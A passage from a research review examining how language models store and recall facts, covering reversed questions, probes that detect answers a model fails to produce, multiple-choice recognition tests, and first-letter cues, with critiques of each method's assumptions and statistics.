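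Models trained on the opposite order, with the description first, could produce the name from the description 85% to 94% of the time. When the same question came with four names to choose from, they scored between 22% and 31%, which is about chance. Lin and colleagues explain this by a bias towards starting from names. When they told models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, most of the facts began with a name. Starting from a name helps only if the model has learned to recall the description from it, and these models had not.

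Models' success on reversed multiple-choice questions therefore shows that they have stored something about the fact, but not that they have stored a link in both directions. Whether failure on the open question counts as ignorance depends on how one defines a fact. Calderon and colleagues treat a fact as a single proposition, so they count a model that can say where Oasis first played as having stored it. But if the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk and the link from the Boardwalk to Oasis have to be learned separately, a model may have learned only one.

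The options may also make some reverse questions easier. In the published example, the reverse question is which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is Friends Again. A model can rule out that option without knowing anything about the band he formed.

### How the definitions widen the gap

To count as encoded, a fact needs one pass in two tries. To count as known, it needs four passes out of four. Some gap between the two scores would appear even if the Wikipedia text made no difference at all. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing any task, with or without context, and that its results on different tasks were unrelated. It would then encode

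$$1 - (1 - 0.9)^2 = 99\%$$

of the facts and know only

$$0.9^4 \approx 66\%$$

of them. GPT-5's actual figures were 95% and 62%.

The tasks are related, since they concern the same fact, and any overlap in the results shrinks the artificial gap. But the published figures suggest less overlap between direct and reverse questions than one might expect. GPT-5 passed both direct questions on 83% of the facts it had encoded, both reverse questions on 74%, and all four on 65%. If success in one direction were independent of success in the other, it would have passed all four on 61%.

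About half of GPT-5's gap between encoding and knowledge comes from the reverse questions. It did not know 35% of its encoded facts, but it failed the direct questions on only 17%. For the other 18%, it answered the direct questions but failed the reverse ones, which is like knowing where Oasis first played but not who first played at the Boardwalk. Calderon and colleagues chose the two definitions deliberately. They argue that one success in a favourable context is enough to suggest storage, while real knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. That standard for knowledge is reasonable, but it means their "recall failures" include facts that a model readily produces in answer to an ordinary question.

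They checked whether wording affected the results by comparing the two phrasings of each question across all models, with and without thinking. None of the 104 statistical tests showed a significant difference, but these tests compared only overall success rates. A model could pass 80% of the facts under each wording and still fail a different 20% each time, so requiring it to pass both would lower its score.

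A fairer estimate of what context contributes would compare the contextual question only with the direct question. The two have the same answer and nearly the same wording, and differ mainly in whether the Wikipedia text comes first.

### Whether the text gives the answer away

The passage before an answer may help a model recall a fact it has stored, or it may supply enough clues for a good guess. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* that a model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" only because the name sounds Swedish. A hundred-word passage, the median length in WikiProfile, contains many more clues than a name does.

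*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) measured how much such clues can help by giving models a passage along with a fill-in-the-blank question. Even with the answer masked in the passage, accuracy rose from 30% to 36%. The gain from context was 21 points on questions where the rest of the passage was enough to reconstruct the masked answer, and 7 points where it was not. The smaller gain might come from true reminding or from clues too weak to settle the answer alone.

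Calderon and colleagues had Gemini reject answers that general knowledge or common sense could supply, such as "Iran" after a passage that gave the Persian name of the Strait of Hormuz. But the filter was not very strict. Its instructions gave a passage about Michael Jackson's "Thriller" as an example of a suitably difficult item. The passage stops just before the name of the horror actor who speaks on the record, and Vincent Price would be an obvious guess. Gemini also saw the right answer when it judged each item and had probably stored most of the facts already, so it was a poor judge of how guessable they were. Turning off thinking prevents a model from writing out a chain of reasoning, but it can still guess in a single step.

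Most of the checks in the paper's appendices deal with other possible errors:

- A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 responses.
- Three ways of handling partly correct answers put Gemini 3 Pro's encoding rate between 98.1% and 98.3%.
- With eight responses per question, the estimated share of facts passed was stable to within about half a percentage point.
- Encoding in the leading models stayed close to its maximum when the pass mark rose from 0.5 to 0.99.
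- Reverse questions remained harder when the analysis included facts that the models had not encoded, and when it compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

The higher pass mark requires a model to be right every time, which rules out lucky guesses but not a good guess that the model makes every time, like "Sweden" for Lindgren.

Still, guessing could explain the whole result only if it succeeded very often. GPT-5 encoded about 95% of the facts, and about 16% of all facts were encoded but failed the direct questions. If GPT-5 had stored neither this 16% nor the 5% that it failed to encode, it would have had to guess about 16 out of every 21 missing facts correctly from the Wikipedia text, or more than three-quarters. That seems too high for names, dates and numbers that had passed even a lenient filter. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts,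 so few passages can have made the answer obvious to a weak model. However, a stronger model can infer more from the same clues, and a guessing rate of 30% or 40% would shrink the recall gap noticeably.

Control facts could settle whether a model has stored a fact or is inferring it from the passage. Testing the model on Wikipedia pages about events after its training ended would show how often it can complete such a passage correctly without having stored the fact. Researchers could also replace only the subject of a passage, for example by substituting an invented band for Oasis. If the model still completes the passage with the Boardwalk, it is relying on the surrounding clues and not on a stored fact about Oasis.

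A model trained without the chosen facts would be a more decisive control, but its training text would need careful cleaning. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, removed from a training set every passage that a model had completed word for word, then trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed some of these passages, often because near-duplicates or shorter overlapping pieces remained. This is less of a problem for WikiProfile as it stands, since a near-duplicate of a Wikipedia page would usually state the same fact. But for the same reason, deleting one page is not enough to make a fact absent.

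### Other facts and newer models

Even if guessing plays only a small part, the 95% to 98% figure applies to facts that models had an unusually good chance to learn. Wikipedia's subjects are fairly prominent, other websites copy and paraphrase its text, and Calderon and colleagues kept only facts for which a Google search gave a single clear answer. They warn that the results may not carry over to other sources. Encoding failures could easily be much more common for facts about a company's internal procedures or a local court case.

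The results also describe models that are no longer the strongest. An August 2026 summary by Calderon and colleagues covers the same 13 models, the most recent of which are from the Gemini 3 and GPT-5 families. Profiling a leading model costs about $500, so testing newer ones would be affordable.

The closest independent evidence comes from a different test in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), which gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. On answers of at least two tokens, this cue corrected 40% to 50% of the errors in every model except the three weakest. Larger models made fewer errors, but the share that the cue corrected did not fall. Sok and colleagues consider this consistent with recall being the bottleneck.

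The two studies' results agree only partly. Both teams tested the Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In WikiProfile, when these models answered without thinking, the share of their failures that involved encoded facts rose with size, from about 36% to 63%. In the newer study, the share of errors that the cue corrected stayed roughly level. The two studies used different questions, and a first token reveals part of the answer, while the Wikipedia text in WikiProfile does not.

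## Recognising or ranking an answer the model does not give

Researchers can test whether a model recognises an answer without asking it to produce one. They give it the right answer and some wrong ones, and check whether it can tell them apart. A model that succeeds may have stored the fact, even if it never answers the open question correctly. Researchers can either compute a score for each candidate and check whether the right one ranks highest, or ask an ordinary multiple-choice question. Both methods can overstate what a model has stored, since the right answer may win only because the others are easy to rule out.

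### Why recognition is easier than recall

Loterre's *generate-recognize theory*, an entry in a French database of scientific terms, describes retrieval from human memory as a search for stored information followed by a decision about whether the result is correct. Recall requires both steps, but a recognition test supplies the candidates, so a person only has to make the decision. Recognition is therefore usually easier, although people in Tulving and Thomson's experiments sometimes failed to recognise words they could recall.

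For general knowledge the advantage can be modest. Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*, analysed the answers of 25 students to 63 questions. The students recalled 16.1% of the answers at the first attempt. When they later saw four options for each answer they had failed to recall, they chose correctly 33.7% of the time, and guessing would have given 25%. If they either recognised an answer or guessed at random, the share $r$ that they recognised satisfies

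$$r + \frac{1-r}{4} = 0.337$$

which gives an $r$ of about 12%.

Even that may be too high, because people often have some basis for a guess. *A Family of Sequential Item Response Models for Multiple-Choice, Multiple-Attempt Test Items* explains that ruling out wrong options raises the expected score. A person who can rule out all three wrong options is certain to be right without knowing anything about the answer itself.

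Norman and colleagues also asked the students to write down anything related that came to mind. For a question about the actor who plays Frasier, "balding" counted as correct partial knowledge. Knowing that the actor is balding is enough to rule out one with a full head of hair. The students wrote an average of 0.61 correct pieces of partial knowledge per question before choosing the right option, and 0.45 before choosing a wrong one. A language model has read about most well-known actors, so it has far more partial knowledge than a student does.

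### Scoring every candidate answer

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge by how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. For a question $q$, let $R$ be the set of right answers, including different wordings such as "NYC" and "New York City", and let $W$ be the set of plausible wrong ones. If $S(q,a)$ is the score of answer $a$, then

$$K(q; S) = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a, b) \text{ with } S(q,a) > S(q,b)}{|R| \times |W|}$$

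where $a$ comes from $R$ and $b$ from $W$. $K$ is the share of right–wrong pairs that the score puts in the right order. A stricter measure, $K^*$, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise. The full definition also averages $K$ over different wordings of the question, but to save computation the experiment used one wording for each.

The score can come from several places. Gekhman and colleagues call a score *external* if it uses only the model's output probabilities. The most direct external score is the probability that the model would write the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

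$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i} P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

A second version corrects for the answer's length. A third, called P(True), is itself a recognition test. In a separate prompt, the researchers show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and record the probability the model gives to "correct" as opposed to "incorrect".

The *internal* score comes from a probe that estimates the probability that a candidate answer is right, using the model's internal state after the model has processed the question and that answer. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal score ranks answers better than every external score does.

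The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all open models, on about 1,700 questions. The questions covered whom a person married, which company made a product, which label represented a musician, and who wrote a book, because these facts have one clear answer and are hard to guess. For each question, the researchers collected the model's greedy answer and another 1,000 sampled answers, and a different model marked them right or wrong. Sampling produced wrong answers that the model itself tends to give, which are harder to reject than random names. The samples lacked the reference answer for 64% of the questions, so the researchers added it.

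The probe ranked answers better than all three external scores for every model and every type of question. Its average relative advantage in $K$ over the best external score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. A 40% advantage would mean, for example, ordering 70% of the pairs correctly where the best external score ordered 50%. P(True) was always the best external score, and the gap was small for Llama because P(True) did well there. So when a prompt asks a model to judge an answer, its output probabilities reflect some of the knowledge it fails to produce.

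### The Volvo B58

One question put to Gemma was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The candidates included two right answers and four wrong ones, making eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Candidate | Marked as | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | wrong | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
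| Volvo | right | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | wrong | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | wrong | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | wrong | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | right | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **$K$** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Answer probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW" and ranks "Volvo Buses" last, so it correctly orders three of the eight pairs of right and wrong answers. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two, for a total of five. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", but a tie does not count. The probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones, so $K$ and $K^*$ are both 1.

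However, the probe gives all six answers a probability below one half, even "Volvo Buses", so judged separately, each would have been classed as probably wrong. It scores "Volvo" only 0.015 above "BMW Group". Both right answers also repeat a word from the question, and a preference for such answers would have produced the same perfect $K$ without any knowledge of buses.

### Right answers that never come up

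For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In some of these cases, the probe still ranked the right answer first once Gekhman and colleagues had added it to the set. They give two figures for how often this happened, based on different criteria.

The larger figure, 9% of all questions, covers cases where the probe scored the reference answer above every wrong candidate although the model had never generated that answer. The smaller figure, 7.2%, covers cases where no correct answer of any kind appeared in the samples, the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, and $K^*$ was 1.

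The 1% limit is very unlikely to explain the difference. An answer with a probability of 1% would be missing from 1,000 samples only about four times in 100,000, because $0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$. Differences in wording are a more likely cause. Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" but did produce "Volvo", so the question could meet the first criterion but not the second.

The models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly with greedy decoding. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised this to 23.7%, and adding the reference answers to the candidates raised it to 32.0%. The last figure could not be achieved in use, because it depends on someone supplying the right answer.

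Gekhman and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the model as knowing these answers perfectly. $K^*$ only shows that the right answer scored higher than the wrong ones in the sample, which may have happened for reasons other than a stored fact. For example, the added answer comes from Wikidata, while the model generated the others. A good check would be to add a wrong answer from Wikidata that the model had never sampled, and see how often the probe ranked it first.

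### Whether the probe reads knowledge or adds it

A probe is itself a trained model, so it might contribute knowledge of its own. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions, none of which appeared in the test. Because a question about a marriage can ask about either spouse, they also made sure that nobody who was the subject of a marriage question in training was an answer in the test, or the reverse. The probe therefore cannot have learned from its training that Volvo Buses makes the B58.

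They also used only training questions that the model had answered correctly by greedy decoding, and paired each right answer with a wrong one to the same question. If they had mixed in questions that the model could not answer, the probe might have learned to detect which questions are easy for the model, which does not help in choosing between two answers to the same question. Another advantage was that the right answers in training were ones the model readily produced, so a probe that had merely learned to favour likely answers would have given low ranks to right answers that the model never produced in sampling.

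Researchers have a standard way to test how much of the work a probe is doing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. They train a second probe on a *control task*, in which the inputs are the same but the labels are random, so that anything it learns comes from its own capacity. The difference is the probe's *selectivity*:

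$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of only five points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that with so small a difference, researchers cannot tell whether the probe found the property they were looking for or exploited something irrelevant. In tests on labelling parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes, which only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal state, were more selective than larger probes of similar accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues used a linear probe, and doubling its training questions to 2,000 barely changed its performance.

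Random labels mainly expose memorisation, though, and memorised labels are useless on new facts. The greater danger for a ranking of answers is that the probe learns a general pattern, such as a preference for complete names. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, therefore argue that researchers should compare a probe with predictions made without looking inside the model. When they had models write out the conclusions of logical arguments, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did. In a 4-billion-parameter model, under strict marking, the text features scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818. These scores are the chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one, so they are similar to $K$, except that they pool answers to different questions.

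The models in that experiment often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. The name of a spouse or a company offers fewer clues to whether it is correct, so text features would probably do worse on the questions in *Inside-Out*. Ranking the answers using only the text of each question and answer would show how much worse.

Villuri and colleagues also object that most apparently hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it answered "yes" every time, although half did not. A probe separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with a score of 0.964. The model always preferred "yes" to "no", but usually more strongly for valid conclusions, so the strength of that preference also separated the two groups, with a score of 0.887. Requiring a stronger preference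 before counting an answer as "yes" raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 0.989, barely above the 0.980 for the output preference.

This does not explain away the 40% gap. If a model is too ready to call every answer correct, all its P(True) scores rise together and their order stays the same, so a badly placed threshold does not affect $K$. The logic task also supplies its premises in the prompt, while *Inside-Out* tests facts stored in the parameters. Another result from Villuri and colleagues raises more doubt about the gap. When they replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary letters, the 4-billion-parameter model's ranking was almost completely reversed under one order of the options. Gekhman and colleagues' version of P(True) also used letters, A for correct and B for incorrect. Their study tested only three external scores, and a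 better-worded prompt might narrow the gap.

Another way to test a probe is to give it the internal states of a different model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. On factual questions, for two of the three models tested, probes given another model's states did about as well as probes given the model's own. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of these questions, so one model's success was a good predictor of another's. On the questions where they differed, probes given the model's own states had an advantage of about 5%. This advantage appeared in all nine factual comparisons and in none of the mathematical ones, so the internal states contain something specific to what each model can recall.

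*Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to name words from their definitions. The average failure rate of five other models on the same word predicted a model's failures better than any probe of its own states. Both of these studies predict whether a model will succeed on a question, but $K$ compares answers to the same question, so the question's general difficulty cannot inflate $K$.

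A probe trained on another model's states could still rank the candidates in *Inside-Out*, but success would be ambiguous because both models may have stored the same facts. Control facts would be more informative, because how often the probe ranked the right answer first for them would show how much of the 9% could be due to guessing.

Even a genuine ranking does not necessarily show that the model has stored the link in the direction of the question. The probe reads the model's state after the model has processed the candidate answer, so the model may have recalled the B58 from "Volvo Buses", as with the reversed multiple-choice questions.

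### Choosing the word that fits a definition

Multiple-choice tests need no probe, and developers can run them on any model. *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) already uses recognition and recall results to help decide whether a model needs new material or training in recall. If a model passes the recognition test only by ruling out the wrong options, it may get training in recall when it needs new material.

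Xia and colleagues examined how much such a test can prove. They collected 2,406 dictionary definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, each with the word it defines. They favoured rare words because models in a pilot could name about 90% of the more common ones. They left out proper nouns and definitions that contained part of the answer. A language model paraphrased the definitions so that the tested models could not simply complete a familiar dictionary entry. It also listed other acceptable answers.

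Six models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, then tried to name the word for each definition. Each model had 21 attempts per definition, one by greedy decoding and 20 by sampling, and Xia and colleagues counted a failure only if none of them contained an acceptable answer. The models failed on 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones. Some of these failures are still words that a model can occasionally produce. Twenty failed samples put an upper bound of about 14% on the chance of success per sample, and another 20 samples produced the word in 11.2% of the English failures and 4.5% of the Chinese ones.

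The recognition test offered the right word and three wrong ones: one with similar spelling, one with an overlapping definition, and a random one of similar length and frequency. The models answered four times, with the right word in a different position each time. Xia and colleagues counted the word as recognised if the model chose it at least three times, counted it as unrecognised if the model chose it at most once, and left it out if the model chose it exactly twice.

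The largest Qwen2.5 model, for example, had to name the belief that countries should conduct their international relations without seeking help from others. It answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, but when given four options, it picked the correct answer, "unilateralism", every time.

Among the failures that the test could classify, recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese. Xia and colleagues put the chance of passing by guesswork at about 24%, even though the test asked each question in four orders. Four independent random guesses would pass only about 5% of the time, but the models nearly always chose the same word in at least three of the four orders, so one lucky guess was enough to pass. The models passed on 88.7% of their English failures and 78.4% of their Chinese ones.

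Norman and colleagues' students recognised only about a third of the answers they could not recall. The materials were too different for a direct comparison. A definition describes its word in some detail, so a model can compare it with each option and choose the best match. Few general-knowledge questions describe their answers so fully, and this difference affects what the models' scores mean.

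### How far elimination can go

Xia and colleagues measured elimination directly by removing the right word from the options for four of the models. In one version they replaced it with an invented word. No model can have stored the meaning of an invented word, but the models consistently chose it for 7% to 39% of the English definitions and 21% to 43% of the Chinese ones, presumably because the other options fitted worse.

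The decoy test instead used a real word, the wrong answer that came closest to fitting the definition. The models consistently chose the decoy in 27.6% to 41.2% of cases. When the right word was among the options, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. This margin is an upper limit on the evidence for stored words, because the right word fits its definition better than any decoy does, and a model that only compared meanings would also choose it more often.

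The decoy rate can be used to correct the ratio. In English, these four models recognised 1,127 of the words they had failed to name and did not recognise 113. Suppose that a model passes on 36% of absent words by elimination. The 113 would then be the remaining 64%, which makes about 177 absent words in all, 64 of them among the 1,127. The corrected ratio is

$$\frac{1127 - 64}{177} \approx 6.0$$

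instead of 10.0. Xia and colleagues get the same figure by correcting each model separately, and their ratio for Chinese falls from 4.3 to 2.7.

The correction depends heavily on the passing rate for absent words. At 80%, the same calculation gives a ratio of only 1.2 to 1. A rate that high is possible because the decoy is a worse match than the right word, and a word's parts may reveal its meaning. A model trained on few uses of "unilateralism" could still infer that it concerns acting on one side alone.

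To find more words that models fail to recognise, Xia and colleagues tested four models on 500 rare words whose parts reveal little about their meaning, such as "muntjac" and "tenesmus". Among the cases where a model failed to produce the right word, it recognised the word in 635 and did not in 18. The wrong options for rarer words came from more distant subjects, so the models could pick the right word by elimination without knowing it.

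Ambiguous definitions are a less serious problem. Three annotators checked whether each definition in the English failures had a single answer, and at least two said it did for 330 of the 640 words. The ratio for those words was still 9.9 to 1.

### Harder options and definitions

Xia and colleagues then made the test harder in two ways. They first replaced all three wrong options with words whose definitions overlapped most with the definition shown. Across all six models, the ratio fell from 11.2 to 5.7 in English and from 4.9 to 3.2 in Chinese. The models still recognised 90% to 98% of the words they could name, so the new options had not made the test unfair.

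The second change added a definition test, in which a model was given only the word and asked to define it, and another model judged the definition. A correct definition of "muntjac" is hard to explain unless the model has stored something about the word. The evidence is weaker for words whose parts reveal some of their meaning, such as "unilateralism" and the many Chinese words that are compounds of meaningful characters. The next table covers the four models given both tests.

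| Words counted as recognised | Compared with | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen from the original options | Words not recognised among those options | 10.0 to 1 | 4.3 to 1 |
| Chosen from the harder options | Words not recognised among those options | 5.0 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| Chosen from the harder options and correctly defined | Words not recognised among the harder options | 3.9 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
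| Chosen from the harder options and correctly defined | All other failures | 1.7 to 1 | 0.65 to 1 |

The third row somewhat overstates recognition because it leaves out words that a model recognised but defined badly. The last row counts these words as unrecognised, along with words whose recognition results were unclear. Under this strictest count, about 63% of the English failures still count as recognised, but only about 39% of the Chinese ones do, so the Chinese ratio reverses, with unrecognised failures outnumbering recognised ones.

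The strictest count errs in the other direction, because a bad definition does not show that a word is absent. The judge sometimes rejected definitions of words that the model could certainly produce, including 22% of those from the smaller Llama model in Chinese. That model had the lowest Chinese ratio of the four, at 0.35 to 1, but the larger Llama model and the smallest Qwen model also fell below 1 to 1. The judge accepted more than 92% of the smallest Qwen model's definitions of Chinese words that the model could name, so judging errors do not fully explain the low ratios.

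The English result is therefore more reliable than the Chinese one, though neither ratio measures how many words the models have stored. The model sees the word in both tests, so it can match the word to a definition either from memory or by inference. Xia and colleagues accept this limit and use recognition only to sort the failures. Their main evidence that the words are stored comes from giving the model the first letter and having it produce the rest. The models' own reports of having a word on the tip of the tongue did not separate the recognised failures from the unrecognised ones.

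## Supplying the first letter or token of the answer

The first letter of an answer reveals much less than a recognition test, which shows the model the whole answer. The model still has to produce the rest, so it cannot succeed just by eliminating the other options. Psychologists have long used such cues to help people find words that they feel are about to come to mind. In late 2026 two teams adapted the method to language models, one for words and one for facts, and in both experiments a single letter or token corrected a large share of the errors. But the cue also narrows the possible answers, so it can help a model guess something it never stored.

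### Words on the tip of the tongue

Brown and McNeill (1966), in *The “Tip of the Tongue” Phenomenon*, read the definitions of 49 rare words, such as "nepotism" and "sampan", to 56 students. Some students could not think of the word but were sure they knew it and felt it was about to come back. Psychologists call this a tip-of-the-tongue state, which Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, define as a feeling about retrieval. Students in this state wrote down whatever they could about the word.

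The students reported 360 of these states. In 233 of them, the researchers could establish which word the student was looking for, and in those cases the student guessed its first letter correctly 57% of the time. Students also listed the words that came to mind as they searched. For "sampan", a type of boat, some of these sounded similar, such as "Saipan" and "sarong", and others had a similar meaning, such as "barge" and "houseboat". Of the similar-sounding words, 49% began with the right letter, compared with only 8% of the words with similar meanings. So the students could recall part of a word's form before they could recall the word.

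Alan Brown (1991), in *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience*, estimates that people have tip-of-the-tongue states about once a week and find the word during the experience about half the time. Koriat and Lieblich (1974), in *What does a person in a "TOT" state know*, used a modified version of the 1966 procedure and found that people could detect some features even of words they said they did not know.

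In the transmission-deficit model of tip-of-the-tongue states, a speaker first selects a word by its meaning and then retrieves its sounds. The connections to the sounds weaken with age and disuse, so the meaning can be active while too little activation reaches the sounds. A rival explanation is that a similar-sounding word comes to mind first and blocks the right one. *The Relationship Between the Phonological Processing Network and the Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon* (2025) describes the debate between the two as long-standing. If weak connections are the cause, hearing part of the word should help, and *The Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon*, a 2026 review, reports that the first sound or syllable often does.

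A first sound could also help a person guess, so James and Burke (2000), in *Phonological Priming Effects on Word Retrieval and Tip-of-the-Tongue Experiences*, hid their cues. They asked 18 young and 18 older adults general-knowledge questions. Anyone who could not answer read ten words aloud, rated how hard each was to pronounce, and then tried the question again. For half the questions, five of the ten words shared sounds with the answer, though usually not its first sound. A list for "abdicate" included "indigent" and "truncate". Nobody reported using the words as clues.

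After a tip-of-the-tongue state, young adults found the answer 69.7% of the time with related words and 47.5% with unrelated ones. Older adults found it 73.6% and 57.8% of the time. When people had said they did not know the answer, they found it less than 9% of the time with either list, and the related words made no reliable difference. In an earlier experiment by Kozlowski, people knew that the cue sometimes rhymed with the answer, and the cue helped them equally whether the word was on the tip of the tongue or unknown. James and Burke attribute that result to guessing. A cue that only aids retrieval should therefore help with stored words and not with absent ones, while a cue that aids guessing can help with both.

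### One letter after 21 failures

Like Brown and McNeill, Xia and colleagues asked for a guess at the word's first letter, using the six models that had tried to name words from their definitions. When they asked this in a new conversation, the models often answered about a different word. A model that could correctly name "adventure" gave its first letter as E, apparently because the definition had suggested "escapade". The researchers therefore asked the question in the original conversation, right after telling the model that its answer was wrong.

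Their main test supplied the letter instead. They took the words that a model had failed to name in 21 attempts, excluded those with unclear recognition results, and added a hint with the first letter of the English word or the first character of the Chinese one. The model then made 20 more sampled attempts. For comparison, they also ran 20 new attempts with no hint and 20 with a wrong first letter or character. The table shows how often at least one attempt was right. The figures for the wrong hint also count one greedy answer.

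| Condition | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| New attempts without a hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The attempts without a hint are a necessary baseline because the researchers had selected words that the models failed to produce. The models would have produced some of them in another 20 attempts anyway, so the letter itself adds about 50 percentage points in English, not 62, and about 30 in Chinese. Every model improved in both languages, by 14 to 55 points.

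The drop under a wrong letter is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than it looks, because a model that follows a false hint has to reject the right word whether or not it has stored it. The result shows that the models used the hint and that the letter must be correct to help.

The effect is clearest with the word "unilateralism", which the largest Qwen2.5 model had failed to name, answering "isolationism" 21 times. When told that the word began with "u", the model produced "unilateralism" in all 20 attempts. It never did so in the 20 attempts without a hint or the 20 with a wrong letter.

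The gain was still 50.5 points on the 330 English words whose definitions most of the human annotators judged to have a single answer. This suggests that the letter did more than pick out the intended word when a definition was vague enough to fit several.

The Chinese models received a larger hint, since a first character is often half of a two-character word, but they recovered fewer words. This fits the recognition results, which also suggested that more of the Chinese words were missing. But the two word lists differ in source and rarity, so the gap may not be due to the languages.

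### Retrieval or a search among known words

A first letter can change a model's answer without strengthening its link to the right one, simply by ruling out competitors. Suppose a model gives each possible answer $a$ to a question $q$ a probability $P(a \mid q)$. If it uses the first letter $c$ perfectly, its new probability for an answer that begins with $c$ is

$$P(a \mid q, c) = \frac{P(a \mid q)}{\sum_{b \text{ begins with } c} P(b \mid q)}$$

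Suppose "unilateralism" has a probability of 0.0005 and all other words beginning with "u" have a combined probability of 0.0001. The model would almost never produce "unilateralism" in 21 attempts. Supplying the first letter raises its probability to $0.0005/0.0006$, or 83%, because the letter rules out "isolationism".

The formula doesn't explain why "unilateralism" ranked above the other u-words. The model may have stored a link from this meaning to this word, in which case the letter helped it retrieve the word. Or it may have compared u-words in its vocabulary with the definition and selected the one whose meaning fit best, which Xia and colleagues call constrained search.

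Constrained search still requires a lot of stored knowledge when the answer is a word. The model has to know that "unilateralism" exists and know roughly what it means, or work out its meaning from its parts. If it knows the meaning, it has stored a link from the word to its meaning, much as a model may be able to say where Oasis first played but not name the band that first played at the Boardwalk.

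A search for a fact may succeed with much less knowledge. Sok and colleagues give the example of the 1900 Olympics. A person who is told that the host city begins with "P" can guess Paris because it is a famous city, without having learned anything about those Games. A successful search for a word is some evidence that the model has stored that word, but a successful search for a fact may show only that the model knows the names of some cities.

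### Tests of the search explanation

Xia and colleagues first tested whether a model could make up the answer from a definition and a first letter. They gave four models definitions of invented words, along with each word's first letter or character. The models produced the invented word in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese cases. This rules out models building words freely from the hint. They could still be searching among real words, since the prompt asked for a real word and such a search would never find an invented one. The test also provides little evidence about lucky guesses, because a guesser has almost no chance of hitting on an arbitrary string of letters.

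A harder test reused the decoys from the recognition experiment, real words that almost fitted a definition. When the hint gave a decoy's first letter or character, the models produced the decoy for 14% to 21% of the English definitions and 11% to 29% of the Chinese ones. There was no reason for them to have learned the decoy as the answer to that definition, so the search must have found it. When the hint gave the correct first letter or character, the models produced the right word for 53% to 73% of the same English definitions and 20% to 46% of the Chinese ones.

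That comparison favours the right word in two ways. First, the scoring accepted synonyms of the right word but only one exact form of the decoy. When the researchers removed this advantage, the models produced the right word 2.0 to 2.9 times as often as the decoy in English and 1.6 to 2.0 times as often in Chinese. Second, the right word fits the definition better than the decoy does, so a search would also favour it.

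To deal with the second problem, they compared right words with decoys that also scored highly for fit. In English, the models produced the right word in 61.8% of cases and the decoy in 32.9%. In Chinese, the figures were not clearly different, at 32.0% and 30.8%. If the English decoy rate is what search can achieve alone, search could account for about half of the letter's success with these words.

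Search does not easily explain the remaining English advantage, but the estimate rests on only 44 definitions, and its 95% interval runs from 8 to 48 points. Even if the right word and the decoy fit equally well, the right word may be more common, or may have appeared more often in training near the words of the definition. Xia and colleagues conclude that their tests cannot separate retrieval from constrained search. To separate them, they would need to find signs of the right word in the model's internal state before giving the hint.

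They also checked whether the hint helped more when the first letter was rare, which leaves fewer words to search. It worked on 65.3% of the English words with the least common first letters, 62.9% of the middle group and 56.1% of those with the most common. But a typical letter in the last group begins only about three times as many words as one in the first, so a search might produce little difference between the groups. From the rarest letter to the most common, the success rate fell by an estimated 23 points, with an interval wide enough to include a rise.

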